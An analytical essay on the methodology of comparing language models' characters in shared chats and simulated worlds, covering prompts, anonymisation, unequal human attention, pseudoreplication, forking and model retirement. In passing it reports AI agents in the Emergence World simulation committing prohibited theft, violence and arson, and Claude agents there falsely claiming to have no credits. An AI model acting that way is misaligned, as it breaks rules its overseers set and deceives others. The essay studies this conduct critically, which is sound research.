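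Gemini's coding is less reliable for some traits than for others. One person checked it on a sample of 609 messages, and their agreement with Gemini averaged 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.93 for short, empty messages but only 0.56 for comments on the conversation, the habit that tends to interest observers of shared chats most. The models also differed least clearly on that trait. Because only one person checked the coding, we don't know whether two people would have agreed with each other any better.

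Claude and Gemini took part only as judges, and the only OpenAI models involved were open-weight ones. The experiment shows how much names and prompts can matter in groups of this kind, but it isn't direct evidence about whether Claude is more earnest than Gemini.

### One model under two names

A researcher can run two copies of the same model to see how much of an apparent difference comes from something other than the model. Suppose two bots, Agent-A and Agent-B, both run on Claude with the same prompt, and a third runs on Gemini. Agent-A comments on the conversation in 24% of its messages, Agent-B in 15% and Gemini in 12%. The two copies of Claude differ by 9 points, so the 12-point gap between Agent-A and Gemini is weak evidence that the models differ, though an observer who saw only those two bots would report that Claude is twice as reflective. El Kandoussi's eight copies of Llama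 were a control of this kind.

Giving the copies different prompts measures how differently instructions can make a single model behave. *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (2026) provides a small example, in which pairs of agents, a designer and a programmer, worked together on a Fibonacci game. In some pairs, both agents ran on the same model. When their role prompts stayed distinct, the copies cooperated but still behaved differently. Someone reading their conversation without the prompts could easily have taken them for two models.

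Act I ran this control informally, and its result points the other way. According to ampdot's project description on Manifund, the bots running on Claude 3 Opus came to identify with each other as a single collective agent, although they had different names and prompts and nobody had told them they shared a model. This suggests something recognisable about Opus came through the invented characters. But the shared identity could also have spread by imitation, as refusals did in that server, and one bot declaring a kinship might have been enough to start it.

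For the same reason, the copies should not always share a chat. If they influence each other, they will grow more alike, and the researcher will underestimate how much names and chance can make copies differ. The researcher can put Agent-A in one chat and Agent-B in another, each with the same set of other models.

### The same prompt or the best prompt for each model

Giving every model the same prompt removes a confounder that an observer can't see, and anyone can repeat the comparison. But the same words don't have the same effect on every model. One of the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used let the agent decline challenges that were in bad faith or off topic, and they had fitted its wording to data from Claude. It raised the rate of declining from 51.5% to 66.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 1.2% to 40.9% for GPT-OSS 20B, and left Llama 3.1 8B at zero. A prompt that somebody has polished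 while talking to Claude may suit Claude best.

Tuning a prompt to each model avoids this, and companies do it before releasing a product. But it creates a worse problem for comparing characters, because whoever does the tuning has to decide what each model is like at its best and then write instructions that make it so. If they believe that Claude is thoughtful and Grok is funny, the prompts may supply both traits. Leaving the prompt empty doesn't solve the problem either. El Kandoussi's experiment shows this, since the differences collapsed.

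Identical prompts are better for comparing models' characters, and tuned prompts are better for choosing between finished products. To check that differences between models don't depend on the wording of an identical prompt, a researcher can write several versions with the same meaning and give each version to every model. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, using a game in which nine models tried to tell copies of themselves from other models imitating them. The relationships between the models mostly held when the researchers paraphrased the instructions, though some models changed in their own ways. If Gemini is gloomy under one wording but not under four others, the gloom is better evidence about the wording than about Gemini's character.

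### Why neutral names hide identity only in part

Neutral names are useful because models treat a partner differently when they know which model it is. In one experiment by Choi and colleagues, one model explained maths problems to another, which then had to solve them. Telling the explainer which model it was helping raised the accuracy of the weaker solvers by up to 10%. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, tended to write shorter explanations for an unnamed solver. In a shared chat with real names, an observer might see o4-mini being patient with one bot and brisk with another, and wrongly attribute the difference to mood.

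Replacing a model's name with a label such as Agent-A doesn't hide its style. Choi and colleagues also asked models which of five families had written a single response, and let them answer that they couldn't tell. Models were best at recognising their own family, and many did so more than 90% of the time.

Judging by the researchers' other figures, this may reflect a habit of answering "GPT" rather than self-recognition. On maths problems, the GPT models scored 0.37 at identifying GPT on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. If they caught 90% of the real cases, an F1 of 0.37 means that fewer than one in four of their "GPT" verdicts was right. A model that said "GPT" nearly every time would get about the same score. Llama 3.3 made a similar mistake when it attributed a summary by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Llama because the writing was concise and formal. A neutral name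 may therefore lead some models to assume that the others belong to their own family.

Models were worse at recognizing other families. Accuracy averaged 33.8% for models released before the guesser's training data ended, and 14.9% for newer ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet guessed the exact version of the models it saw at most 26% of the time. Models that all came out recently may therefore often fail to recognize one another, at least at first. Most models guessed better after three turns of conversation than after one, but the GPT and Claude models did not reliably improve.

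Newer models seem to be better at telling model families apart. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analyse political statements under one shared system prompt, with their identities removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right family 70.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It recognised Gemini more often (96.9% of cases) than itself (79.1%), GPT-5.2 (62.2%) or Mistral (43.6%). Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance.

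With 40 labelled examples, Claude's accuracy rose to 99.6%. A long chat could supply such examples by accident. Dietrich notes that Gemini models sometimes mention that Google trained them. If one does, the other bots can connect every earlier message under its label with Gemini. GPT-5.2 revealed its identity less directly, by repeatedly using the phrase "not verifiable as stated".

Style can also mislead. In one game in Mitropolsky and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro pretended to be Claude Opus 4.6, and a real Opus 4.6 was the judge. Opus asked whether its partner was performing "Claude-ness", and Gemini confessed to playing the part of a tragic AI. Opus found the confession so typical of a reflective Claude that it grew suspicious, but it still decided that it was talking to a Claude.

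Dietrich concludes that only rewriting the messages would fully hide who wrote them. In a study of character, rewriting would remove some of what the researcher wants to measure, since a favourite phrase or a way of apologising can be part of a character. The researcher could instead score the original messages and show the other participants paraphrases written by another model. The participants would then be reacting to paraphrases that might have lost a joke or a sharp tone.

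## Unequal human attention

Paraphrases can hide a model's style from the other models in a chat, but the people in the channel usually know which bot is which and treat them differently. This can distort a comparison of the models' characters in three ways. First, a model that somebody teases will write different messages from one that somebody asks for a recipe. Second, people ask questions that fit a bot's reputation, such as asking the gloomy bot how it is feeling and the wise bot for advice, and each bot answers what it was asked. Third, people quote the striking messages and forget the rest, so outsiders see only the striking ones.

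### A visitor's suggestion to Claude Opus 4

According to AI Digest's account of the AI Village's merchandise contest, visitors could still post in the agents' chat around Day 90, and one suggested that Claude Opus 4 adopt a "dark overlord" persona. For days Opus wrote about its empire and typed evil laughs, until Adam Binksmith asked it to stop.

A visitor suggested the persona, and Opus took it up readily and kept it going. That may reflect Opus's character, though its own earlier messages would also have encouraged it to continue. None of the accounts mentions a visitor making the same suggestion to the other agents, so we can't tell whether o3 or Gemini would have played the part for longer or turned it down. Most models may be as willing as Opus was to play a role on request in the middle of a job.

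The summary on AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4*, the agent's profile page, attributes the persona to a "bizarre sense of theater" and doesn't mention that the visitor suggested it. Someone who read only the profile would think the persona was Opus's own idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both this summary and the account that does mention the visitor.

Visitors posted false market news where all four agents could read it, which allows a slightly fairer comparison. They claimed that squirrel merchandise was up 225% and that a presidential decree had subsidised Japanese bears. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped its planned design, a neural network blooming like a flower, and drew a Japanese bear. AI Digest's account of the contest also credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a squirrel shirt, but the human editors of Gemini's own story, which AI Digest also published, say that only Gemini acted on the news. Even if the editors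 are right, Gemini was still choosing a design when the news arrived, while o3 had been struggling with a CAPTCHA and, without a shop, had little chance to show whether it would be fooled.

### Gemini's distress and the pep talk

In the usual account of Gemini's crisis, the staff closed the chat to visitors, Gemini despaired, and a pep talk revived it, but several things changed at each of these steps.

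Closing the chat took away practical help as well as company. Opus 4 had once spent more than 75 minutes trying to create its store before a visitor pointed out that the store's name was too long. Gemini lost that kind of help as its failures and its notes about them were piling up and the contest deadline was approaching. It could still write to the help desk, and did, but it ignored the reply. The other three agents lost their visitors at the same time, but none of them published a plea for rescue. This is the best evidence in the episode that Gemini's distress came partly from the model, but it is weak, since the other agents had different troubles and one fault in Gemini's terminal was real.

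Gemini published its plea on 9 July 2025, and two staff members stepped in the next day. One of them, Zak, worked out that Gemini had been clicking in the wrong places, and its computer got a full restart. The diagnosis, the restart or the encouragement could each have helped. The improvement may not have been immediate, since Gemini's negative wording peaked several days after the help in Tekofsky's rough count.

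Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, ran an experiment much closer to a controlled version of this episode. They gave nine models the same tasks, many of them number puzzles with no solution, and rejected every answer with prepared replies such as "No, that's not right. Try again." They collected 4,000 responses per model, and a judge model scored each for frustration from 0 to 10. In the longest version, with eight turns, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, reached a score of 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for every model from another developer. Google's Gemini models also showed raised distress, and Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for its "frankly astounding inability" to solve a puzzle. Since all the models received the same scripted replies, unequal attention can't explain the difference.

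Claude Sonnet 4 judged the responses and might have favored Claude. But when GPT-5-mini rescored 260 of them, 78% of its scores were within one point of the originals.

Soligo and colleagues also tested reassurance. They told Gemma at the start that it was naturally calm, and added encouragement to each rejection, such as "whether you find a solution or prove it's impossible, both are wins". In three-turn conversations, its average frustration fell from 4.3 to 2, although 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or more. Reassurance alone can therefore make a large difference to a model of this family. But Gemma received it before and during the trouble, whereas the Village staff gave their pep talk afterwards and to a different model, so the experiment shows only that the pep talk could have worked.

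When Gemini relapsed in 2026, visitors had been out of the chat for months, so it didn't need a human audience to become convinced that an adversary was at work. A week after the other agents had talked it out of that belief, its notes still contained the correction, but AI Village reports that Gemini now blamed bugs instead and was no better at its tasks. Its habit of blaming its surroundings continued after the change in who was paying attention to it, so the habit is more likely to be part of its character than either the despair or the recovery.

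### Claude 3 Opus as the carer

In Act I, the attention came from another bot, Arago, which called on Opus to steady Llama 405B Instruct. Opus helped, but ampdot's account on Manifund doesn't mention it offering to, so the episode doesn't show that Opus looks after the group unprompted. Llama had recovered by itself on another occasion, so it might have done so this time.

Arago's choice of helper may have reflected Opus's reputation more than its ability. Two other bots, Keltham and January, also ran on Claude 3 Opus when ampdot listed the bots, but there is no report of anyone summoning them to calm Llama. If the model were unusually good at this, they should have been too, unless their prompts suppressed the ability. If people in the channel usually turned to Opus in a crisis, the base model that Arago probably ran on would likely have written a message that did the same.

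ampdot then chose the incident as one of four scenes to illustrate life in the server. In another of the four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to moderate a debate, which also looks like taking care of the group. To find out who the carer was, an observer would have to count how often each model received a request for help, how often it then helped, and how often it stepped in unasked. If Opus had received twelve requests and Sonnet one, and both helped three times in four, Opus would have about nine rescues to its name and Sonnet would probably have one.

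### Expectations that fulfil themselves

Psychologists have studied how a reputation can bring about the behaviour it predicts. In *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat* (1963), Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave twelve students five rats each to train in a simple maze. They told half the students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other half that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The rats were actually ordinary ones that the researchers had labelled arbitrarily. Over five days, with ten trials a day, the supposedly bright rats averaged about 2.3 correct runs a day, and the supposedly dull ones about 1.5. The students with "bright" rats also reported handling them more often and more gently.

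The rats couldn't know their reputation, so it could affect them only through how the students treated them. Errors in how the students recorded the runs might also explain part of the result. In a 1968 review, Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver argued that most studies of this kind hadn't clearly shown an effect, and that misjudged or misrecorded data could explain some of those that had.

In Rosenthal's best-known study, *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), he and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, were about to make rapid progress. After a year, those pupils had gained about four more IQ points than their classmates, with almost all of the difference in the two youngest grades. Critics objected that the test was unreliable for children of that age. In 1984, Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 such experiments and found that the effect was largest where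 teachers had barely met their pupils, and close to zero where they had known them for more than about two weeks. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed the research in 2005 and concluded that self-fulfilling expectations exist in classrooms but are usually small, and that teachers' expectations mostly predict results because they are accurate.

The remaining effect is modest, and it is larger when people know less about whomever they are judging. By analogy, it should be strongest among newcomers to a server who have read about the bots but never talked with them. Misrecording matters less in a shared chat because the software keeps the text. Expectations could influence a bot more than a pupil, though, because a pupil brings years of other experience to school, while a bot's context may consist largely of what people in the channel have just written to it.

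A model can come to fit its reputation even if it has no special tendency. Suppose every model writes gloomy replies to 30% of questions about how it is coping and to 5% of other messages. If half the messages to Gemini ask how it is coping, 17.5% of its replies will be gloomy. If only one in twenty messages to Claude asks this, 6.25% of Claude's replies will be. An observer who counted every reply would find Gemini nearly three times as gloomy, although both models respond the same way to the same kind of message.

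### Which messages people quote

Suppose two models, A and B, post 2,000 messages each, and 40 of each model's messages (2%) are odd. A is more famous, so people read 60% of its messages but only 20% of B's. They see 24 odd messages from A and 8 from B, and quote half of them, 12 from A and 4 from B. Someone who reads only the quotations will think A is three times as odd as B. If fame also makes people quicker to quote A, so that they quote three quarters of the odd messages they see from A and a quarter of those they see from B, they will quote 18 from A and 2 from B.

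Counting the dull messages as well as the odd ones corrects for unequal attention. People read 1,200 of A's messages and 400 of B's, and 2% from each were odd. Even an accurate collection of quotations can't give a rate, because it leaves out the number of messages that nobody quoted.

Opus 4 sent 4,899 messages in the Village, and its profile quotes it twice, once as the dark overlord gloating over a form for creating a store and once shouting in triumph over a number puzzle. Gemini's plea has drawn even more lasting attention. *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026) quoted it at length seven months after Gemini published it, as one of the most interesting things to have happened in the Village. The contest summary wrongly says that Gemini never listed a product, which fits its tragic reputation, but Gemini listed a T-shirt and made four sales.

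Grok 4, which Tekofsky had called bland, had the highest proportion of negative wording in her count, but it left no memorable plea for people to quote. The proportion was below 6% for every agent, and Grok had spent little time in the Village, so the count doesn't show that Grok was gloomier than the others.

Sometimes a striking message results from human attention that readers can't see. Moltbook, where only AI agents were supposed to post, became famous in early 2026 for posts in which agents discussed their consciousness or founded a religion. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examines how many of these posts had a person behind them. The agents' software woke them on a timer, so an agent running by itself should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person prompting it would make the intervals less regular. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their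 mean, and treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with enough posts to measure, 15.3% fell in the autonomous range and 54.8% in the human one. None of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li traced four to accounts with signs of human involvement.

If someone picked six of those accounts at random, four or more would fall in the human range about 44% of the time, and none would fall in the autonomous range about 37% of the time. The viral posts may therefore have had no more human help than ordinary ones. But human help was common enough that a striking post on such a site isn't good evidence of what a model does unprompted.

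### Whether skilled attention reveals more

People who explore models this way answer these worries by saying that models reply indifferently when tested indifferently, and that a model shows its character only to someone who knows it well and keeps talking to it. ampdot argued for Act I on similar grounds, and one participant commented on Manifund that the models' personalities don't come through in ordinary one-to-one chats.

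The experiment by Soligo and colleagues supports part of this. In the eight-turn conversations, Gemma's average frustration rose from 1.5 after the first turn to 5.5 by the last. With prompts taken from ordinary users, no model scored 5 or more before the third turn. A test that asked each model one question would have missed the largest difference in the study. The explorers deserve credit for noticing the distress informally before anyone measured it.

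Bringing out the distress took persistence but no skill from the person talking to the model, because the follow-ups were fixed in advance. When a test requires adapting to the replies, software can do that too. Soligo and colleagues used a program in which one model probed another with dismissals and threats, choosing each move as it went. Such a program can put the same effort into every model, which an enthusiast with a favourite is unlikely to do.

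People are also more skilled at talking to some models than to others. When janus and ampdot settled a dispute in Act I, they used a tag meaning "out of context" that people had originally developed to steer Claude. Explorers who have spent months learning how to talk to Claude may find depths in it that they would also find in Gemini after the same practice. A comparison could test this by having them practice with each model for the same number of hours before judging it.

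A skilled explorer may also create the traits they find. One visitor's suggestion was enough to turn Opus 4 into a villain, and a patient explorer could surely get much stranger things out of it. To check whether a model is only performing a trait, a second explorer could try to draw out the opposite one. If the model becomes cheerful as easily as it became melancholy, the explorers have learned about its range. If it keeps returning to melancholy despite the second explorer's efforts, that is evidence about its character. Tekofsky thinks Gemini 2.5's sadness is such a case, and says in *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests* that other people were running into it too. Reports from people who had never heard of the Village would count for more than reports from its audience.

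### Making the attention equal

A researcher can script the human side of a chat, as Soligo and colleagues did, or remove it. The Village now comes close to removing it. Binksmith says that the staff send a message to set each goal and typically one to four more during the week. Outsiders can still email the agents, and the staff give some agents extra attention through their prompts. The Gemini agents, for instance, get two extra reminders about clicking and using tools because they kept making the same mistakes. A milder measure is to let people in but tell the agents that they may ignore them, as the staff did when they reopened the chat after the merchandise contest. However, models may differ in how well they follow that instruction.

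Even with no humans in the chat, the agents give one another unequal attention. According to Opus 4's profile, other agents asked it to do things 40 times, and it asked them four times. It agreed to 97% of the requests and followed through on 83%. Those percentages are better than the totals for judging how obliging it was, because they account for how often others asked.

If people take part in the chat, the researcher can fix the number and content of the messages addressed to each bot. Each bot might get ten questions, five objections and two compliments, in the same words and from the same person. Scripted follow-ups will sometimes fit a reply badly, and the conversation will feel stilted. A looser method is to let people write what they like but hide which model is behind each name, so that a model's reputation can't affect how they treat it, at least until they recognise its style.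 The people scoring the messages should not know which model is which either.

Quotations from a chat can be selective, so the whole log should be published. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* contains about 123,000 chat messages from agents and humans, together with the agents' notes, their computer sessions and a dated list of changes to the scaffolding. It doesn't include the exact prompts, and researchers have to request access. Anyone with such a log can look up what visitors wrote to Opus before it took on the villain role, and how many of its messages were in that role.

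In the example that comes with the dataset, the Claude agents have used the word "genuinely" 2.3 times as often as all the other agents combined. This compares total uses, which depend on how much each group has written, so each total needs to be divided by the group's word count before the comparison can describe a difference in style.

Researchers can choose a rule for which messages to quote before they read a log. Quoting every 500th message would give nine from Opus 4, probably most of them progress reports. A fixed rule like this can miss rare behavior entirely. If 100 of Opus 4's 4,899 messages had been in the villain's voice, nine picked at random would include none of them about 83% of the time. To show striking messages, researchers can instead quote the three from each model that score highest on some measure, and give the number of messages they came from.

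## Why one conversation is not enough

A complete log protects a comparison from selective quotation, but even a long log may record only one chat. Each message in a chat responds to earlier ones. If one bot makes a joke early on and two others join in, the next hundred messages may be playful, and an observer who counts jokes will find plenty from every bot. Without that first joke, the same bots might have had a serious discussion. Hundreds of messages from one chat therefore provide much less evidence about the bots' characters than hundreds of separate observations would.

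### What sixty messages are worth

Suppose a bot comments on the conversation in 30 of its 60 messages. If the messages were independent, an observer could report a rate of 50%, plus or minus about 13 points. But messages from the same chat tend to be more alike than messages from different chats. The correlation r measures how much more alike they are, from 0 if sharing a chat makes no difference to 1 if every message in a chat gets the same score.

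The error in an average of m messages from one chat has a larger variance than it would if the messages were independent. Survey statisticians, who face the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages, call the factor by which it grows the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 60 messages and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.2 = 12.8. The 60 messages therefore give about as much information as 60 / 12.8 ≈ 5 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √12.8, from 13 points to about 45, so the bot's usual rate could be almost anything.

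A longer chat hardly helps. At the same correlation, 600 messages are still worth only about 5 independent ones, and no number of messages from one chat can be worth more than 1/r. Ten messages from each of six chats, still 60 in total, would be worth about 21. The formula assumes that all pairs of messages in a chat are equally alike, but neighbouring messages are probably more alike than messages hours apart. If the resemblance faded completely with time, a long chat would be worth more than the formula gives.

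An observer needs more than one chat to correct for this, because r can't be estimated from one. Imagine that one model comments on the conversation in 90% of its messages in every chat. Another does so in 90% of its messages in half its chats and 10% in the other half, depending on how the chat begins. A single chat with a rate of 90% could come from either model. For the first model, r is 0, and 60 messages from one chat give as much information as 60 independent messages. For the second, r is 0.64, and 60 messages give only as much information as about one and a half independent messages.

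### Pseudoreplication

A replicate is a fresh, independent run of the same set-up. Suppose an ecologist adds fertiliser to one pond, leaves another alone and takes 50 samples of water from each. The 100 samples may give a very precise measure of how the ponds differ, but the ponds might have differed without the fertiliser, so the ecologist needs more ponds to learn what it does.

Hurlbert (1984) named this mistake pseudoreplication in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. It means testing for the effect of a treatment when the researcher has not repeated the treatment, or when the repetitions are not independent. He found it in 27% of the 176 published studies he examined, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

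Hurlbert's later commentary, *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (1993), lists simple, temporal and sacrificial pseudoreplication among the most common errors. A researcher makes the simple error by treating 60 messages from one chat with Claude and 60 from one chat with Gemini as 120 independent observations. The temporal error would be to visit the same two chats every day for a month and count each visit as a new test. Sketches from the AI Village, which runs one copy of each model, are open to this error. The sacrificial error is to run ten chats with each model but pool all the messages, which discards the information needed to estimate r.

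Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the worry about pseudoreplication comes from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomisation and statistical independence. Hurlbert himself, replying to another critic about twenty years after his review, wrote that researchers can validly use statistical tests on some experiments that lack replicated treatments. An observer who only wants to know whether Claude talked more than Gemini last night can count the messages and doesn't need replicates. But a claim about character also covers conversations the observer hasn't seen, so the number of separate chats matters.

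### Five simulated towns

In spring 2026, the start-up Emergence AI put ten agents at a time into a simulated town for 15 days (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026, *Emergence World*). Each agent had a role, such as risk researcher or conflict mediator, and started with three credits. It also had more than 120 tools, some of which let it punch another agent, steal credits or burn down a building, although the rules prohibited violence, theft and arson. Agents had to spend credits to recharge their energy, which drained constantly, and they died if it ran out. They could also make laws at the town hall if 70% of the voters agreed.

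The five worlds had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four used a single model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The crime totals in the table come from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | Agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crime rose steadily to the end |
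| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All the agents died within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All the agents died within seven days, without casting a vote |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Crime rose quickly, then levelled off as agents died |

Angelo (2026) reported the results in *Fortune* under a headline that called Claude "the safest" and said Grok had "committed 180 crimes". The headline presented the history of one world as a judgment on each model. Emergence AI had said it was not making causal claims about the models, but its wording was not always so careful. Akkil and colleagues write that a high crime count under identical rules indicates a tendency of the model rather than the environment.

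The crime totals also depend on how long each world lasted. Gemini's agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days and Grok's committed 183 in about four, which is roughly 46 a day in both worlds. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, but they did so little that they failed to keep themselves alive, so the low total may not reflect a gentle character. Claude's world was worst for a kind of lying that the researchers could check against the credit records. On 18 occasions, agents there begged for credits and claimed to have none when they still had some. Grok's world had four such cases, but it lasted a much shorter time.

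Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI say that they ran each configuration "several times", and that the numbers varied but the general course of each world stayed the same. They don't say how many runs there were or how much the numbers varied. The results and the released logs come from one "representative" run of each world, so outside readers can't check how typical those runs were. They describe their results as single-run claims and make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

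The total number of crimes in the mixed world is uncertain. The announcement gives 352, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The two counts may come from different runs or use different definitions, and neither document explains the gap.

A single run of each model supports little beyond a description. Suppose one world with Grok and one with Claude are equally likely to collapse. If exactly one collapses, it will be Grok's half the time. If each model has three worlds and exactly three of the six collapse, the chance that all three are Grok's is only 1 in 20. One collapse in one run is also evidence only against collapse being very rare, since even a 5% probability would produce it one time in twenty. Three collapses in three runs would be just as likely if the probability were 37%, as would ten in ten if it were 74%. If a result is reported to have happened "several times",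 the strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many times that was.

The ten agents in a world don't count as ten independent runs, because they talk to, rob and vote with one another. Agents that share a model can also behave differently. Three agents in the mixed world ran on Gemini. Flora, the resource strategist, committed a crime in 7.8% of its actions, compared with 0.6% for Anchor, the conflict mediator, even though Anchor was instructed to use physical confrontation. Someone who watched only Anchor would have a very different impression of Gemini from someone who watched only Flora.

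Emergence AI also concluded from the mixed world that Claude's agents had picked up coercive habits from their neighbours, which would be a case of partner influence. According to the paper's breakdown, Claude's two agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by Kade, the risk researcher. A single bad day for Kade could explain all three. The change in Grok was much larger. Its agents committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other and 0.4% in the mixed world. At the higher rate, they would have committed about 105 crimes in their 2,277 actions in the mixed world, but they committed 10. This is better evidence of partner influence, but it still comes from comparing one world with one other.

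Running Emergence AI's set-up several times would show how much chance affects the outcome, but it would not answer every question about the models, because each run would use the same models and prompts. All the models were cheap, fast versions, not the companies' best, and the Grok version doesn't write out its reasoning before it replies. Each agent's prompt also named the model that powered its "brain".

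### Forking a conversation

Running a long chat forty or fifty times can be expensive. Forking is a cheaper form of repetition, in which the models continue an existing conversation again from an earlier point. The software reuses the messages up to that point, so the models don't have to write them again.

Forking is a good way to tell whether a striking message was a fluke. If Gemini despairs in message 200 of a chat, a researcher can go back to message 199 and generate 50 separate replies from there. If Gemini despairs in 40 of them, despair was the likely response at that point, and if it despairs in only one, the original message was a fluke.

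But all 50 forks share the same 199 messages. If Gemini had been complaining for the last twenty of them, every fork inherits the complaints. To see how much this matters, suppose a judge scores how much more reflective one model is than another. The difference between them varies from one starting conversation to another with a variance of 9, and from one continuation of the same start to another with a variance of 16. With S starts and K forks of each, the variance of the error in the average difference is

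9/S + 16/(S × K)

The square root of this variance gives the typical size of the error, in points.

| Starts | Forks of each | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 9.32 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.22 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.7 |

Fifty forks of one start leave an error variance of 9.32, and a million would still leave about 9. Ten starts with five forks each also use 50 continuations but reduce the error variance to 1.22. The design effect gives the same answer. Differences measured in forks of the same start have a correlation of 9/25, or 0.36, so 50 forks give only as much precision as about 2.7 separate conversations.

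The best mix of starts and forks depends on how many messages a start takes. Suppose a start takes 40 messages and each forked continuation takes 20. Ten starts with five forks each need 1,400 messages. Seventeen starts with two forks each need 1,360 and leave an error variance of 1.0, so two forks per start would be the better plan here. A researcher can estimate the two variances only by trying several starts and forking some of them more than once. Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates with the same topics and roles, which tests how much continuations vary but can't show how much the starts matter.

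Observers also tend to fork a conversation because something interesting has just happened in it, so a model may seem gloomier or wilder across 50 forks than it would in 50 ordinary chats. Forking is harder when agents act outside the chat, because a fork copies the text but not the rest of the world. To fork the AI Village's merchandise contest, the staff would have needed a new set of shops and customers for every copy.

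### Models that change or disappear

Repeating an old chat also requires the old model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet as retired in October 2025, Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Claude Opus 4 in June. Requests to a retired model fail on Anthropic's own platforms, so researchers who rely on those platforms can no longer rerun Act I's scenes with Opus and Sonnet, or the merchandise contest with its original agents. Some other platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own retirement dates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in Emergence AI's peaceful world, will stay available until at least February 2027.

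According to xAI's *Migration Guides*, the company retired the Grok version used in the collapsed world on 15 May 2026, but its name still works and now leads to Grok 4.3. *Fortune* published its article about the collapse 13 days later. Anyone who repeats the experiment with the original settings will get a different model and no error message. They may then take a surviving world as a sign that the first collapse was a fluke, or a second collapse as confirmation of the original finding, without having run the original model.

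The names of other models are not much more reliable. Akkil and colleagues record their OpenAI model only as "gpt-5-mini", without a date. Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters* reports that OpenAI planned to remove the dated version, gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, on 11 December 2026. A user on OpenAI's developer forum asked in *Clarification needed* whether the undated name would keep working and which model it would then refer to. Google had announced no shutdown date for the Gemini model that Emergence AI used when Vu_Thanh_Tung asked about it on Google's forum, in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*. The reply said that preview models get at least two weeks' notice, and two weeks is very little time to plan and run a series of replicates.

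People who compare models in consumer apps may lose access to them sooner than developers do. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI would remove these models from ChatGPT in February but would not change developers' access through its API at that time.

Settings can disappear as well. According to Anthropic's list, the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. Earlier versions already rejected any temperature other than the default for Claude 4.7 and later models. Researchers who recorded a chat at 0.5 can't repeat it with those models, even though the models are still available.

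Anthropic writes in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that "each Claude model has a unique character" and acknowledges that retiring models restricts research on them. It has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases for as long as the company exists, but this doesn't give outsiders access to them. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models publicly available grows roughly in line with their number. It also interviews each model before retirement in "one or more special sessions" and keeps the transcripts. These interviews may be valuable, but a single session is open to the same doubts as a single chat.

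Open-weight models avoid much of this trouble, because a researcher can keep a copy and run it years later. Researchers who run the model through a provider can still lose access to it, as El Kandoussi did when his provider withdrew a version of DeepSeek R1. With closed models, it is safest to run the replicates in the same weeks as the original chat.

### The explorers' thousands of conversations

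People who have explored models for years can fairly reply that they don't judge from one conversation. Their impression of a model may rest on thousands of conversations with different openings and partners, far more than an experiment with ten starts. In the example above, a thousand separate conversations would reduce the error variance to 0.025. These people may also have noticed patterns that nobody has thought to score.

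Thousands of conversations provide less evidence if they aren't independent. Explorers often fork conversations, and 2,000 continuations of 20 starts provide only about as much evidence as 55 separate conversations under the same assumptions. The same person may also have held all the conversations. If an explorer's habits give all their conversations with a model a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand of them provide about as much evidence as ten conversations with ten different people. Agreement between several explorers would be stronger evidence, unless they influenced each other's opinions, for example in the same Discord server.

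A record of every conversation, including the dull ones, could settle these questions, but memory can't. For each conversation, it would give the date, the exact identifier of each model, the system prompts and settings, and the participants. For each fork, it would also give the parent conversation and the message where the two separated. An outsider could then count the separate starts, estimate r for any trait and check whether the trait appears with more than one explorer. Much of this material may already exist, since Anima Labs built ChapterX to log every request and reply and to export conversation histories. Publishing it would require either getting consent from the people in the channel or removing their messages, and removing them would make the models' replies harder to interpret.

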